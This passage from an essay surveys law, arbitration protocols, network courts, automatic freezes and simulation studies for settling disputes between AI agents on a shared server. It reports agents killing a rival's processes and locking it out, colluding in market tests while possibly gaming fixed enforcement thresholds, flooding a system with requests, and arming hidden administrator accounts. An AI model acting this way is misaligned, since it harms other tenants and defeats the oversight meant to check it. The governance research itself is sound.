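Some limits on self-defence apply whether or not the agents have agreed to them. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it an offence to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, and it has no exception for self-defence. A company may block an intruder on its own network, but it risks prosecution if it follows the intruder back to another machine and deletes the stolen files there. Counterattacks can also harm innocent people, because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked.

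The case of a shared server is less clear, because both agents already have administrator rights on it. The act also covers commands that intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and damage includes making data or a system unavailable. Killing the builder's processes or locking out the security agent might qualify. That would depend largely on what the host's terms allowed each tenant to do, and on what the people at each firm knew and intended, since criminal law cannot punish the agents.

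Members of Congress have tried several times to allow more self-help against cyberattacks. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, could not have destroyed other people's data, and could still have faced civil lawsuits. Neither version passed, nor did a 2021 bill that called for a study of the idea.

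In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the President commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers to capture enemy ships. Only those with a commission could use this power, so even if the bill became law, it would not give firm A's agent a general right to strike back.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a more useful model for the server. It lets companies take defensive measures on their own systems and, with written consent, on another organisation's. The measures may not destroy or substantially harm systems whose owners have not consented. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November for a limited period. A hosting contract could likewise have each tenant agree in advance that its neighbours may suspend its processes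 under stated conditions.

American law is more tolerant of self-help against physical machines. In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015), Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo consider what a person may do about a robot that seems threatening, such as a drone that may be filming her through a window. They apply the usual reasonableness test and argue that people should have quite broad rights to protect their privacy by force, because a court can do little once the drone has left with its recordings.

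They also expect people to overreact to unfamiliar machines. To reduce this risk, they propose banning armed robots, requiring markings that show what a robot can do, and giving each robot a serial number that identifies its owner. They are writing about people defending themselves against machines, but the reasoning also applies to agents on a server. A security agent has less reason to attack first if it can see what the builder is for and whom to contact about it.

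### What a rule for the server would settle

The server's terms could combine several of these ideas. They could require a tenant to announce any bulk change, alter no more than two files a second and keep the old versions. A neighbour that objected would first have to send a query. If it got no answer within 30 seconds, it could suspend the process, but it could never kill the process or touch another tenant's accounts. An update of 300 files would take at least 150 seconds, so a neighbour that noticed it at the start would have time to send a query, wait for an answer and suspend the update before it finished.

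These terms would decide much of the original dispute. The builder broke them if it rewrote the files unannounced, the security agent broke them by killing the builder's processes, and the builder broke them with the lock-out. Nobody would have to find out what either agent believed, just as blame under RSS doesn't depend on what a driver intended.

Rules of this kind are most useful for settling which rule applies, one of the four questions in such a dispute, provided both sides have accepted the same rule. Ships sail under an international agreement, and tenants sign a contract with their host, but an agent from outside may not have accepted any rules. The rules do not establish what happened. They can require agents to keep the necessary records, and they reduce the number of facts that matter, but the firms could still disagree about whether a log is complete or whether the security agent's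 query arrived.

The rule is easy to apply where it uses numbers, because anyone with a reliable log can count the files changed each second, though the limit may be too low for an urgent repair. A rule that relies on judgement, as Rule 17 does with the word "apparent", adapts better to new situations but leaves more to decide afterwards. The terms also don't say how to divide the cost when both firms have broken them, which is likely if each side overreacted.

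Most of these rules leave enforcement to someone else. Wikipedia relies on administrators to block a faulty bot, and drivers and shipowners may end up in court. MPAC comes closest to enforcing its own rules, because its coordinator rejects changes to frozen files. But the coordinator can reject only changes that pass through it, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to write to the files directly.

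## What neutral arbiters have been proposed, and how would they work?

Even detailed terms for the server would leave firm A and firm B some points to argue about. Proposals for settling such points differ mainly in who decides: an arbitrator the principals have agreed on, a court built into the agents' network, a judge whose rulings the other agents enforce, or a system the parties build together. Most of these arbiters exist only as designs.

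### Arbitrators chosen by contract

Two internet drafts adapt commercial arbitration to disputes between agents. In commercial arbitration, the parties to a contract agree to accept a private judge's ruling. Internet drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. They lapse after six months unless their authors replace them. Both drafts are individual proposals, not adopted standards.

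Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, describes a service that agents can use without waiting for their principals. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs the first version of this service and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The draft, from October 2025, expired in April 2026. A case would go through six stages:

1. **Filing.** The claimant's agent sends the service a signed message that names the other side, the breach, the sum claimed and the agreement in which both sides accepted this procedure. The service checks the message, opens a case and notifies the other side.
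2. **Response.** The other agent admits or denies each point and may make a counterclaim. If it doesn't answer in time, the service may rule against it.
3. **Evidence.** Both agents submit logs, contracts, messages, financial records or expert reports, each with a fingerprint, a timestamp and a signature. The service records every step in a chain where each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, so any later alteration would show.
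4. **Choice of neutral.** The service should publish a register of human and AI neutrals with their qualifications, workload and results in tests for bias. Kotecha prescribes no method of choosing but recommends panels that mix people and AI systems.
5. **Ruling.** The panel signs an award in two versions, one for programs to read and one for people.
6. **Enforcement.** The award sets a deadline for the loser to comply. It may also name a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can transfer the money automatically.

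The parties can use the same messages for mediation, or for expert determination, in which a specialist finds the facts and applies a formula already in the contract. Kotecha gives the example of a $5,000 claim over a service that took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond.

The security agent on the server could file a claim at two in the morning and attach its logs. But the two firms would need to have agreed to use this procedure, and tenants who rent space on the same machine may have no contract with each other. The hosting company could solve this by writing the agreement into every tenant's lease.

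Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, sets out the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, published in April and revised in September. Stone points out that a tamper-evident record can prove what an agent did without proving that this was what its principal wanted. The protocol covers transactions between businesses in the United States, and works like this:

1. **Consent.** When a principal deploys an agent, it signs a mandate that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees.
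2. **Filing.** An agent that notices a problem may send a flag, a short notice that binds nobody. Only principals may file a dispute. The fee is 10% of the transaction's value, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $1,000.
3. **Evidence.** Software settles whatever it can check, such as a broken signature or an expired permission. Claims about quality or unclear instructions go to arbitrators, and both sides can submit files.
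4. **Choice of neutral.** A random draw, which anyone can verify afterwards, selects the panel from a pool that SwarmSync has vetted. AI panels decide smaller disputes, while any worth more than $1,000 go to people.
5. **Ruling.** An AI panel has four hours to decide and a human panel has 24. Either side may appeal once, to a new panel of five, four of whom must agree.
6. **Enforcement.** The payment stays in escrow, which means that a third party holds it, until the dispute ends. The ruling then releases it to the seller, refunds it to the buyer or splits it.

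In Stone's example, a small business tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland, and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The agent flags the mistake, and the business agrees and pays $25 to file a dispute. The panel finds that the instructions were unclear, returns $175 to the business and gives the seller $75. The business also gets half of its fee back.

The two drafts disagree about standing, the right to bring a dispute before an arbiter. Kotecha gives it to agents, while Stone reserves it for principals because the law treats an agent program as carrying out a transaction, not as a party to it. Stone's April draft credits this rule to "socratic-mentor", one of a panel of agents that helped design the protocol. A principal may delegate filing, for instance to a compliance team. If it doesn't, a flag the security agent sends at night has no effect until someone at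 firm A reads it, and the flag lapses after 72 hours, or 14 days in the protocol's highest tier.

Stone intended the April draft to become a standard and presented the mandate as enforceable under American arbitration law. The more cautious September revision is only informational, and in it Stone warns that enforceability depends on the jurisdiction and the facts. Under the April draft, the buyer also got a refund if the arbitrators missed their deadline. Stone now recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing another panel, so that nobody can win by preventing the arbitrators from working, although a table in the revision still has the old rule.

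The protocol fits the server dispute badly, because neither firm bought anything from the other and no payment is in escrow. A panel can only transfer money, so if it sided with firm A, it could not order the builder to restore the security agent's access. It could compensate firm A if every tenant had paid a deposit in advance.

Organisations could instead write their own dispute clause, which Reid and colleagues recommend for any group whose agents share an environment under agreed rules. Without one, recovery can stall because each principal claims that its own agent acted correctly. The clause would name the arbitrators, set the standard of evidence and give the parties a period in which to cancel high-value commitments. For the server, it could also require remedies that neither draft includes, such as restoring a neighbour's access within an hour.

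Such a clause needs a record that both sides accept. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. Firm B's signature wouldn't prove that the builder's entries were true, but it would stop firm B from changing its story later. Reid and colleagues also warn that such dispute procedures work "only at human speed". The clause also wouldn't bind an agent from outside the agreement.

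### Courts built into the network

Some designs make accepting the court's authority a condition of joining the network. The agents' owners then don't need separate contracts with one another, and the network can punish an agent by restricting what it can do there.

One version, described in *Accord* (2026), is a jury system designed for the Solana blockchain. Jurors join a pool by depositing collateral. A person or a program can file a dispute by submitting a question, a list of possible answers and a digital fingerprint of the evidence. The system draws jurors at random, and each submits a sealed vote and reveals it later, so jurors can't copy one another. Jurors who fail to vote lose part of their deposit. Anyone may pay for an appeal to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of three would be followed by one of seven and then one of 15. The design relies on a Schelling point,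 an answer that people who can't communicate would each expect the others to choose.

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes Kleros, an older blockchain court, as its model. In an early test, Kleros invited people to submit pictures of dogs to a list and offered a bounty to anyone who got a picture onto it that clearly showed a cat. Somebody got a picture of a white cat in the snow onto the list and claimed the bounty. Kleros objected that the cat was not clear enough, and the jurors agreed. Since nobody thought the animal was a dog, the jurors had to decide what "clearly" meant. An arbiter on the server might similarly have to decide what "threatens" means.

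Chaffer and colleagues want courts that decide disputes between agents at machine speed and remain open to review by human legal institutions. A court could suspend an offending agent or limit its access to parts of the network. To stop an offender from returning under a new name, they would give each agent an identity that its owner can't transfer or discard, and require agents to show it before doing anything consequential. This requirement addresses a weakness of tit for tat, which works poorly against intruders who open a new account for every attack.

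*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing power among three branches of the network. Ruan objects that in current systems each agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions. Under the proposal, one branch would set the rules for a task, another would carry it out on attested hardware, and a third would check the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. The third branch would refer disputes to a judicial body run through a blockchain. Ruan illustrates the design with a cross-border financial settlement in which a panel has 72 hours to resolve a dispute, but this example is not a trial of the design. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a foundation that promotes its own blockchain and token.

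If the server worked this way, the builder would have to submit its new files for checking before replacing the old ones. The original fight would probably not start, because the security agent would never see hundreds of live files changing without explanation. But urgent repairs would also have to wait, and the security agent might have to wait before killing a process if the network classifies that as irreversible.

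*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes replacing the judge with a verifier that compares an agent's records with an exact rule. If the records are authentic and show a breach, the agent's user is paid at once. The user is also paid if the records are missing or altered, or if the provider has sent no evidence after three days, so a payment doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule. If the verifier hasn't decided after ten days, the user can withdraw the claim.

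If such a policy covered neighbours as well as users, firm A could collect for the hours when its services were unguarded, and no one would have to decide who was the aggressor. Firm B would also have a strong reason to keep complete logs. The rule would be difficult to write, because a program can check whether the builder removed another tenant's access but not whether removing it was a proportionate response.

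### A judge whose rulings the parties enforce

Courts of this kind need a network that can carry out their rulings. *What Is Law?* (2012), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, presents a model with no central enforcer. A single institution only classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and the parties themselves punish the wrongful conduct.

In one model, a seller who trades with two buyers is tempted to cheat. Losing one customer wouldn't deter the seller, but losing both would. A buyer who stops trading also gives something up, so neither wants to boycott the seller alone. If the buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, neither can predict when the other will join a boycott. A public ruling on whether the seller cheated solves this problem, because each buyer knows that the other has heard it. A buyer who was not the victim joins the boycott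 because it wants the same protection if it is cheated later.

Suppose 12 tenants on the server warn each other about intruders. Firm B gains 30 points by permanently locking out the security agent, and loses 5 for each neighbour that stops warning it. If the 11 neighbours judge for themselves and only five blame the builder and stop warning firm B, it loses 25 points and still has a net gain of 5. If all 11 follow a judge's ruling against the builder, firm B loses 55 points, for a net loss of 25. The judge needs no administrator rights, since each tenant controls whom it warns.

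The judge needs rules that the tenants can predict. Chaffer and colleagues describe a later account, based partly on Hadfield and Weingast's work, in which such an institution must decide cases in a way that is public, stable, impersonal and predictable in new cases. It must also be able to settle ambiguities and let its rules develop. This judge differs from the mediator in the bargaining model, who kept the peace between the parties by keeping their statements secret.

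The tenants must also find the rulings generally acceptable. A tenant that disagrees with a particular ruling may still join the boycott to preserve the system, but it has no reason to if the judge usually decides against its interests. If too few tenants act on the rulings, the judge is in practice only a mediator. If firm A and firm B are the only tenants, nobody else can join a boycott, and the ruling adds little to the threats they can already make.

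### An arbiter the parties build

The parties may not trust any existing judge. The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that AI systems could jointly construct a successor that they all trust. If every party watches each step of the construction, none has to rely on another's claims about what the new system contains.

On the server, the two firms could replace the security agent and the builder with one agent that both maintains and guards the library. That agent would have no other agent to fight, but the firms would first have to agree on how it should weigh a risk to firm A's billing service against a delay to firm B's work. The bargaining problem would return at that stage, because a firm that expects to win a fight can demand better terms. A more modest option would be to keep both agents and add an arbiter that holds the keys to the shared library and gives access to whichever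 agent is entitled to it.

Inspecting an arbiter like this may be easier than inspecting the agents, for several reasons:

- It can be small. A program that only applies agreed limits and releases keys might have a few hundred lines, which current methods could verify. Nobody can do that for an agent that runs on a large language model.
- It needs no secrets of its own. Firm B may refuse to show its builder's instructions to a competitor, but neither firm has a reason to hide the arbiter's program. The arbiter could even read both agents' secrets and report only its ruling, like the sealed box in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposal.
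- It saves work. If 12 tenants all inspect one another, that takes 132 inspections, and 11 more whenever one of them changes its agent. If they all inspect one arbiter, it takes 12.

But firm A can know that the arbiter is fair and still not know whether the builder will obey it. The arbiter solves this for the library by holding the keys, because the builder can't rewrite files that it can't open. The arbiter would need similar control over everything else that the agents might fight about, including their administrator accounts.

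An arbiter would also be harder to inspect if it had to make judgements. A short program can count how many files change in a second, but deciding whether a response was proportionate would probably require a language model. Attestation could confirm which model was running, but not how it would decide a new case.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposed in August 2026 that every space probe carry an enforcer. Each probe would need to carry both a judge and the means of enforcement, because a remote arbiter would be too far away. A signal from the nearest star beyond the sun takes more than four years to reach Earth, so a probe there could not wait for a ruling or expect help against another probe.

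A counterpart on the server would be a small program, installed with every agent, that blocks whatever the tenants' agreement forbids. It could act as fast as the agent does. But two such programs might reach different decisions if they had different evidence. The security agent's program might record a rewrite as unannounced, while the builder's had a record of the announcement. The programs would need a shared log, or some way to exchange evidence before either acted.

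### How the arbiters compare

In this table, "shared judge" is Hadfield and Weingast's model, and "jointly built arbiter" is the version that holds the keys to the library.

| Arbiter | Standing | Evidence | Remedy | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotecha's service | Agents | Signed logs, contracts, messages, expert reports | Mostly money | A smart contract, or the loser's compliance |
| Stone's protocol | Principals; agents may only flag | Proof of the agent's actions, and the agreed criteria for the job | Release, refund or split of a payment | Escrow |
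| Dispute clause in Reid and colleagues | Whoever the clause names, normally the principals | Shared log with signed entries | Whatever the clause allows, including cancellation | The contract and, in the end, the courts |
| Jury in *Accord* | Any person or program | Material whose fingerprint the filer recorded | One answer from a fixed list | Programs that act on the answer |
| Judicial body in Ruan | The network's checking branch refers cases | Audit records signed by hardware | Blocked results, lost deposits or suspended payments | The network |
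| Shared judge | Any party that others would support | Whatever the public rules admit | A public finding that conduct was wrongful | The other parties, by boycott |
| Jointly built arbiter | Both agents | Anything the agents let it read | Granting or withdrawing access | The arbiter itself, through the keys it holds |

Kotecha's and Stone's remedies suit a failed purchase, where one side wants its money back. After a defensive intervention, the injured side may care more about regaining access, restoring files and preventing another strike. The dispute clause and the jointly built arbiter can address these needs directly. A jury could do so only if its list of possible answers included these remedies and a program could carry them out.

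### What has to happen before the ruling

Under the terms suggested for the server, an update of 300 files could finish in 150 seconds. Stone's AI panel would have four hours to decide, and the panel in Ruan's example about three days. Even an AI neutral in Kotecha's sample register, which answers within five minutes, might respond after the update had finished. None of these periods includes the time a principal takes to file. Unless somebody stops the damage first, the arbiter can decide only compensation.

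Courts can order interim measures, such as a freeze, while a case is pending. Kotecha's procedure has no such stage between filing and award. Stone's escrow acts as a simple freeze, because money loses little value if it is held for a few hours. A server is harder to freeze, because stopping the builder may leave a security hole open and stopping the security agent leaves firm A's services unguarded.

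*AgentCity* (2026) describes an automatic freeze. When an agent's behaviour crosses a threshold for abnormality, the network stops it and seals a snapshot of its full working context, the tools it had used, its messages to and from other agents, and any unfinished output. A human adjudicator reviews the snapshot and chooses one of four outcomes. If the freeze was a false alarm, the agent resumes its work. It may also resume under corrected instructions, such as to leave billing files alone. If the agent was unsuited to the job, another agent takes over, and after a serious violation the whole job ends.

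This design freezes whichever agent looks abnormal, which biases it in disputes about self-defence. A builder that rewrites hundreds of files may look more abnormal than a security agent that kills a process, because security agents normally kill processes. If the interim measure stops only the builder, firm A gets what it wanted before anyone has asked whether it was right.

Chaffer and colleagues describe a scheme from researchers at Google DeepMind that also starts with automatic measures. Overseer agents watch for harmful behaviour, and automatic controls pause transactions or isolate agents while preserving the evidence. Human experts decide only the novel or serious cases. The host could run the overseer agents and automatic controls on the server.

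For firm A and firm B, a useful order would suspend the rewrite and forbid any attack on the builder. It would restore the last working version of the library, since a half-updated one could bring down a third tenant's website. The security agent would keep watching for outside intruders but lose its power over the builder's processes. The host would copy both agents' logs before either agent could edit them. These measures have to run at a level that neither agent's administrator rights can reach, such as the software that manages the virtual machines, or the agents could undo them.

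How long the freeze should last depends on what delay costs. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the rewrite is an attack, which would cause $10,000 of damage, and that delaying a genuine update costs $50 an hour. The freeze then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, at an average cost of 0.98 × $50 = $49 an hour. It is worth ordering if the ruling comes within about four hours, so Stone's AI panel would be just fast enough. If a panel took 72 hours, the freeze would cost $3,528 on average, so the host should let the update go ahead and keep copies of the old files, unless it has stronger evidence of an attack.

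A party may also want the freeze for its own sake. If firm A prefers the old library, its agent could raise an alarm every night and win by delay. Courts often require someone who asks for an interim order to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be unjustified, and the host could likewise take $50 an hour from firm A's deposit. Agents could also exploit the triggers if they were public, and Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds of automatic controls on shared resources for this reason. But firm B can't reasonably be expected to respect a limit it doesn't know. The host could publish the rules of conduct and the way to challenge a freeze, and keep secret only how it detects suspicious behaviour.

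The order also needs a rule in case the arbiter misses its deadline. If the freeze continues, firm A keeps the library it prefers, and if the freeze ends, firm B gets its update. Appointing another panel, as Stone recommends for escrow, only prolongs the freeze. As with compulsory arbitration, the firms could more easily agree on this rule in advance, when they rent the space.

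## Do arbiters help, and how can they fail?

The evidence on whether such arbiters help comes mainly from simulations in which researchers gave a group of agents some other kind of authority.

### Agents that submitted to a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) tested whether language-model agents would leave a state of nature in the way Hobbes described. Nine agents, all running on OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo, lived in a simulated world where food was scarce. Each day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, give something away or rob another agent. A victim could resist, in which case the stronger agent would probably win, or concede and become the robber's subordinate, entitled to the robber's protection.

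The agents often robbed and resisted one another at first, but in all four runs with the standard settings, they ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, most with altered settings, robberies fell from 39.1% of all actions before a single ruler emerged to 3.7% afterwards. Robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31.2% to 1.0%, while farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%.

The design made much of this likely. The instructions told the agents that they were self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained them and that they had to rob when food ran short. They also said that a superior would punish anyone who cheated in a trade, so the agents knew of this benefit of having a ruler before any ruler existed. Conceding was permanent, and an agent that conceded took its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. Subordinates could not resist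 their ruler, so resistance was bound to become rare once everyone had submitted.

Even so, whether agents submitted to a ruler depended on the simulation's settings. Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to unite under one ruler, compared with 21 days in a typical standard run. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable answers, the agents did nothing but rob and resist.

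### A vote to stop moving

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, tested a different authority on much simpler agents. Four programs moved around a grid of 16 squares, claimed the squares they crossed and learned by trial and error which moves earned points. On its turn, an agent earned one point for each square it held. An agent that invaded another's square gained 10 points, and the victim lost 25.

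The agents regularly voted on whether to "defer" to a sovereign. If at least three of the four voted to defer, all four stayed where they were for a round, collected the points for their land and received a bonus. If the vote failed, those who had voted for it lost 10 points. Long also let each agent learn from the others' experience. Agents with all these features learned to defer reliably, and invasions fell to zero. Ordinary learners improved slowly and kept relapsing.

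But the ordinary learners could also vote and receive the bonus. They were unable to learn from the bonus or from one another's experience. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how agents learn to accept an authority than of what the authority does for them, and it is based on three trials of each kind.

Long's sovereign prevented invasions by stopping all movement, without deciding any disputes. A host could similarly prevent fights over a shared library by forbidding every update. Stopping movement also preserved the borders the agents had when they voted, so an agent with eight squares would keep earning four times as much from its land as an agent with two, however it had acquired its squares.

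### Written rules and fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test, although of collusion rather than self-defence. Two agents managed competing firms that made the same two products, and every round each agent chose how much of each product to make. They could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each firm had one product largely to itself. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

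Some pairs had no rules against collusion, and others had a written ban in their instructions. A third group faced enforcement by a program that watched what the firms produced. It began with a warning, then imposed fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended a firm for several rounds. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. The program applied fixed thresholds and used no AI model. Each regime had 90 runs:

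| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The threat alone was rarely enough, since the program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

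The enforcement program penalised firms based on how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised, and the researchers scored collusion with the same kinds of measures. The firms may have learned to keep those measures low while coordinating in some other way, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The program also sent firms regular notices about their status and how to improve it, so the fines may not fully explain the drop in measured collusion.

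This kind of enforcement works by making collusion unprofitable. If collusion earns a firm an extra *G*, and the firm has a probability *p* of receiving a penalty that costs it *S*, the penalty is large enough when *pS* is at least *G*. For example, if the extra profit is $100 and the program penalises half of all offences, the penalty must cost the firm at least $200.

An agent that acts out of fear is harder to deter. Suppose the security agent estimates a 30% chance that the builder's rewrite is an attack that would cause $10,000 of damage. Doing nothing costs firm A $3,000 on average. If an arbiter catches half of all unjustified strikes and fines firm A $1,000 for each, the fine adds 0.7 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $350 to the average cost of striking, so the agent will still strike. A fine of about $8,600 would deter it, but the agent would also let through the 30% of such rewrites that are attacks.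 The arbiter would do better to make waiting safer, for instance by freezing the rewrite or keeping copies of the old files.

The enforcement program also had an easier task than an arbiter on the server would, because everyone could see how much each firm had produced. On the server, firm A and firm B may disagree about what happened.

### Judges that get it wrong

Fixed thresholds cannot settle questions of proportionality, so an arbiter on the server might have to rely on a language model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied how well a weaker model can judge a disagreement between stronger ones. Two models gave different answers to an expert-level exam question, and the judge had to find the right answer after reading their arguments. When each model had to defend its original answer to the end, the judge was right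 49.2% of the time, which is about chance, since one of the two answers was supposed to be correct.

The judge's accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models worked together to find exactly where they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge then had either an agreed answer to check or a narrower question to decide. But two models can agree on a wrong answer, and a weak judge may not notice.

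An arbiter on the server could similarly have the two agents work out what they disagree about before it rules. They might discover that they agree on what happened and differ only over whether killing the processes was necessary. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and say a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. Agents that represent rival firms have a motive to mislead the judge. Exam questions also have known answers, so researchers can count the judge's mistakes, but questions about proportionality have no answer key.

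Anthropic tested how well its models deal with a lying witness. An agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped enough for the agent to catch the lies by comparing them. Stronger models were harder to fool. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An arbiter would also have the advantage of knowing that the parties might lie, which nobody had told the agents in this test. But these agents could check the liar's reports against those of three honest scouts. In a dispute between two agents, there may be no third account to check unless the host keeps its own logs.

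A panel of judges does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Arbitrators should therefore each read the whole record instead of dividing it among themselves.

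### A judge built on the parties' model

An arbiter may also share the parties' blind spots. When Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. A tendency to misread evidence could be just as widely shared. If the security agent mistakes a bulk update for an attack, a judge based on the same model may make the same mistake when it reads the log.

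Adding more copies of the judge would not solve this. If three judges each make mistakes independently in 20% of cases, a majority will be wrong in 10.4% of cases. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the panel will be wrong in 20% of cases, the same as a single judge.

Using judges from different developers may not prevent them from making similar mistakes. In the market experiment, mixed pairs colluded at least as much as same-model pairs when there were no rules, with average collusion scores of 3.22 and 2.98 respectively. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment measured firms' behaviour, not judges' mistakes.

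There is also reason to expect a judge based on the same model to correct some of the parties' errors, because it would read evidence from both sides, which neither agent had when it acted. Anthropic observes that copies can behave differently when their contexts differ. The judge's rulings would also be easier to predict, since a party could put its case to another copy first. The arrangement is harder to defend if only one side's agent shares the judge's model. Firm B could then reasonably ask for a different judge.

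### Capture, overload and disobedience

The ruler in *Artificial Leviathan* shows how the strongest party can take over the role of an authority. It became ruler because other agents stopped resisting it, and it could then take their food and land whenever it liked. The low robbery rate afterwards does not prove that it ruled gently, because in a group of nine the ruler takes only one in nine of the actions. If it robbed its subordinates on a third of its days and no one else robbed, the group's rate would be only 3.7%.

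Dai and colleagues gave their agents no way to appoint a neutral outsider, so the experiment doesn't show that every authority ends up like this. Tenants on a server could choose an arbiter in advance and forbid it from owning anything there. That protection would fail if the strongest tenant later gained the power to replace the arbiter or change its rules.

An arbiter can also break down because everyone depends on it. When Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with up to 30 automated requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Agents that file complaints automatically could overwhelm an arbiter in the same way, and an agent that benefits from delay might do so on purpose. Filing fees and a limit on each tenant's complaints would help. A backup arbiter would protect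 against a hardware failure, but not against a flood of complaints that reached both arbiters.

A ruling is also of little use if the loser ignores it. The written ban in the market experiment suggests that agents may disregard an unenforced rule that costs them profit. But that ban was a general instruction, and agents might respond differently to a ruling on their own case. *Mediation and Peace* showed in theory that an arbiter without power can still help if its proposals leave each side at least as well off as fighting would. If a ruling would leave either side worse off than fighting, it needs a means of enforcement, such as control of the keys to the library or a boycott by the other tenants.

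Some disobedience may also be unintentional. CLASHarness found that agents often leave the last steps of a job undone, so a losing agent might accept a ruling and still leave a hostile script running. The arbiter should therefore check that the loser has complied.

### How an arbiter can affect arming

A system for settling disputes can change what the parties do before any dispute begins. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019), Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues treat a destructive war as a kind of punishment for getting into a dispute. An institution that makes war less likely weakens this punishment, which can encourage states to arm. In their model, direct peace talks make peace more likely for any given level of arming, but the talks also lead to more arming and, in the end, to more wars.

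An extension of the earlier mediation example shows how this might happen. Two agents dispute disk space worth 100, and a fight would reduce its value to 70. Suppose an agent can give up 14 to become strong, perhaps by setting up a hidden administrator account. A strong agent facing a weak one gets 70 and the weak one gets 30, while two weak agents get 50 each. Without talks, two strong agents always fight and get 35 each.

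An agent that becomes strong gains an extra 20 against a weak opponent and 5 against a strong one. If a share *q* of the agents is strong, its average gain is 20(1 − *q*) + 5*q*. When *q* is 40%, this equals the 14 it gives up to become strong. Both sides are then strong in 16% of disputes, all of which end in a fight.

Suppose talks allow two strong agents to settle one time in five, with each getting 50. A strong agent then averages 38 against a strong opponent, 8 more than a weak agent would get. The average gain from becoming strong becomes 20(1 − *q*) + 8*q*, which equals 14 when *q* is 50%. Both sides are then strong in 25% of disputes and fight in four fifths of those, so 20% of disputes end in a fight, compared with 16% without talks.

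Meirowitz and colleagues find that a suitable mediator avoids this problem. It brokers peace more effectively than direct talks do and also reduces arming, even though preventing arming is not part of its job. The numerical example again suggests why. The table shows how much more a strong agent gets than a weak one, before the cost of arming, when half of all agents are strong:

| Institution | Advantage of being strong |
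|---|---|
| No talks | 12.50 |
| Direct talks | 14.00 |
| Best mediator | 8.75 |
| Even split that nobody can refuse | 0 |

The mediator's secrecy makes strength less valuable by keeping a strong agent from always insisting on 70. Fewer than half of the agents would then arm themselves at a cost of 14, although the mediator would have to adjust its plan as arming fell. Under a compulsory even split, strength brings no advantage, so nobody has a reason to arm. Compulsory arbitration would therefore reduce arming as long as the arbitrator ignored the parties' strength and nobody could escape its ruling.

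Other kinds of outside help can backfire. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues later concluded, in *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022), that some interventions promote peace, but that natural forms of intervention create incentives that largely defeat their purpose. A host that promises to repair all damage might have this problem. Its backups would make agents less afraid of being attacked, as in the hold-or-strike game, but an agent would also lose less by starting a fight.

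These models assume that agents arm only when they benefit from it, but language models may arm even without a benefit. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) describes simulated international crises in which every language model tested tended to build up its military, although it could have gained political stability by disarming. Those language models are now old, but if current agents behave similarly, removing the incentive to arm may not be enough. The host may also have to limit the access rights each agent can acquire.

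### The missing comparison

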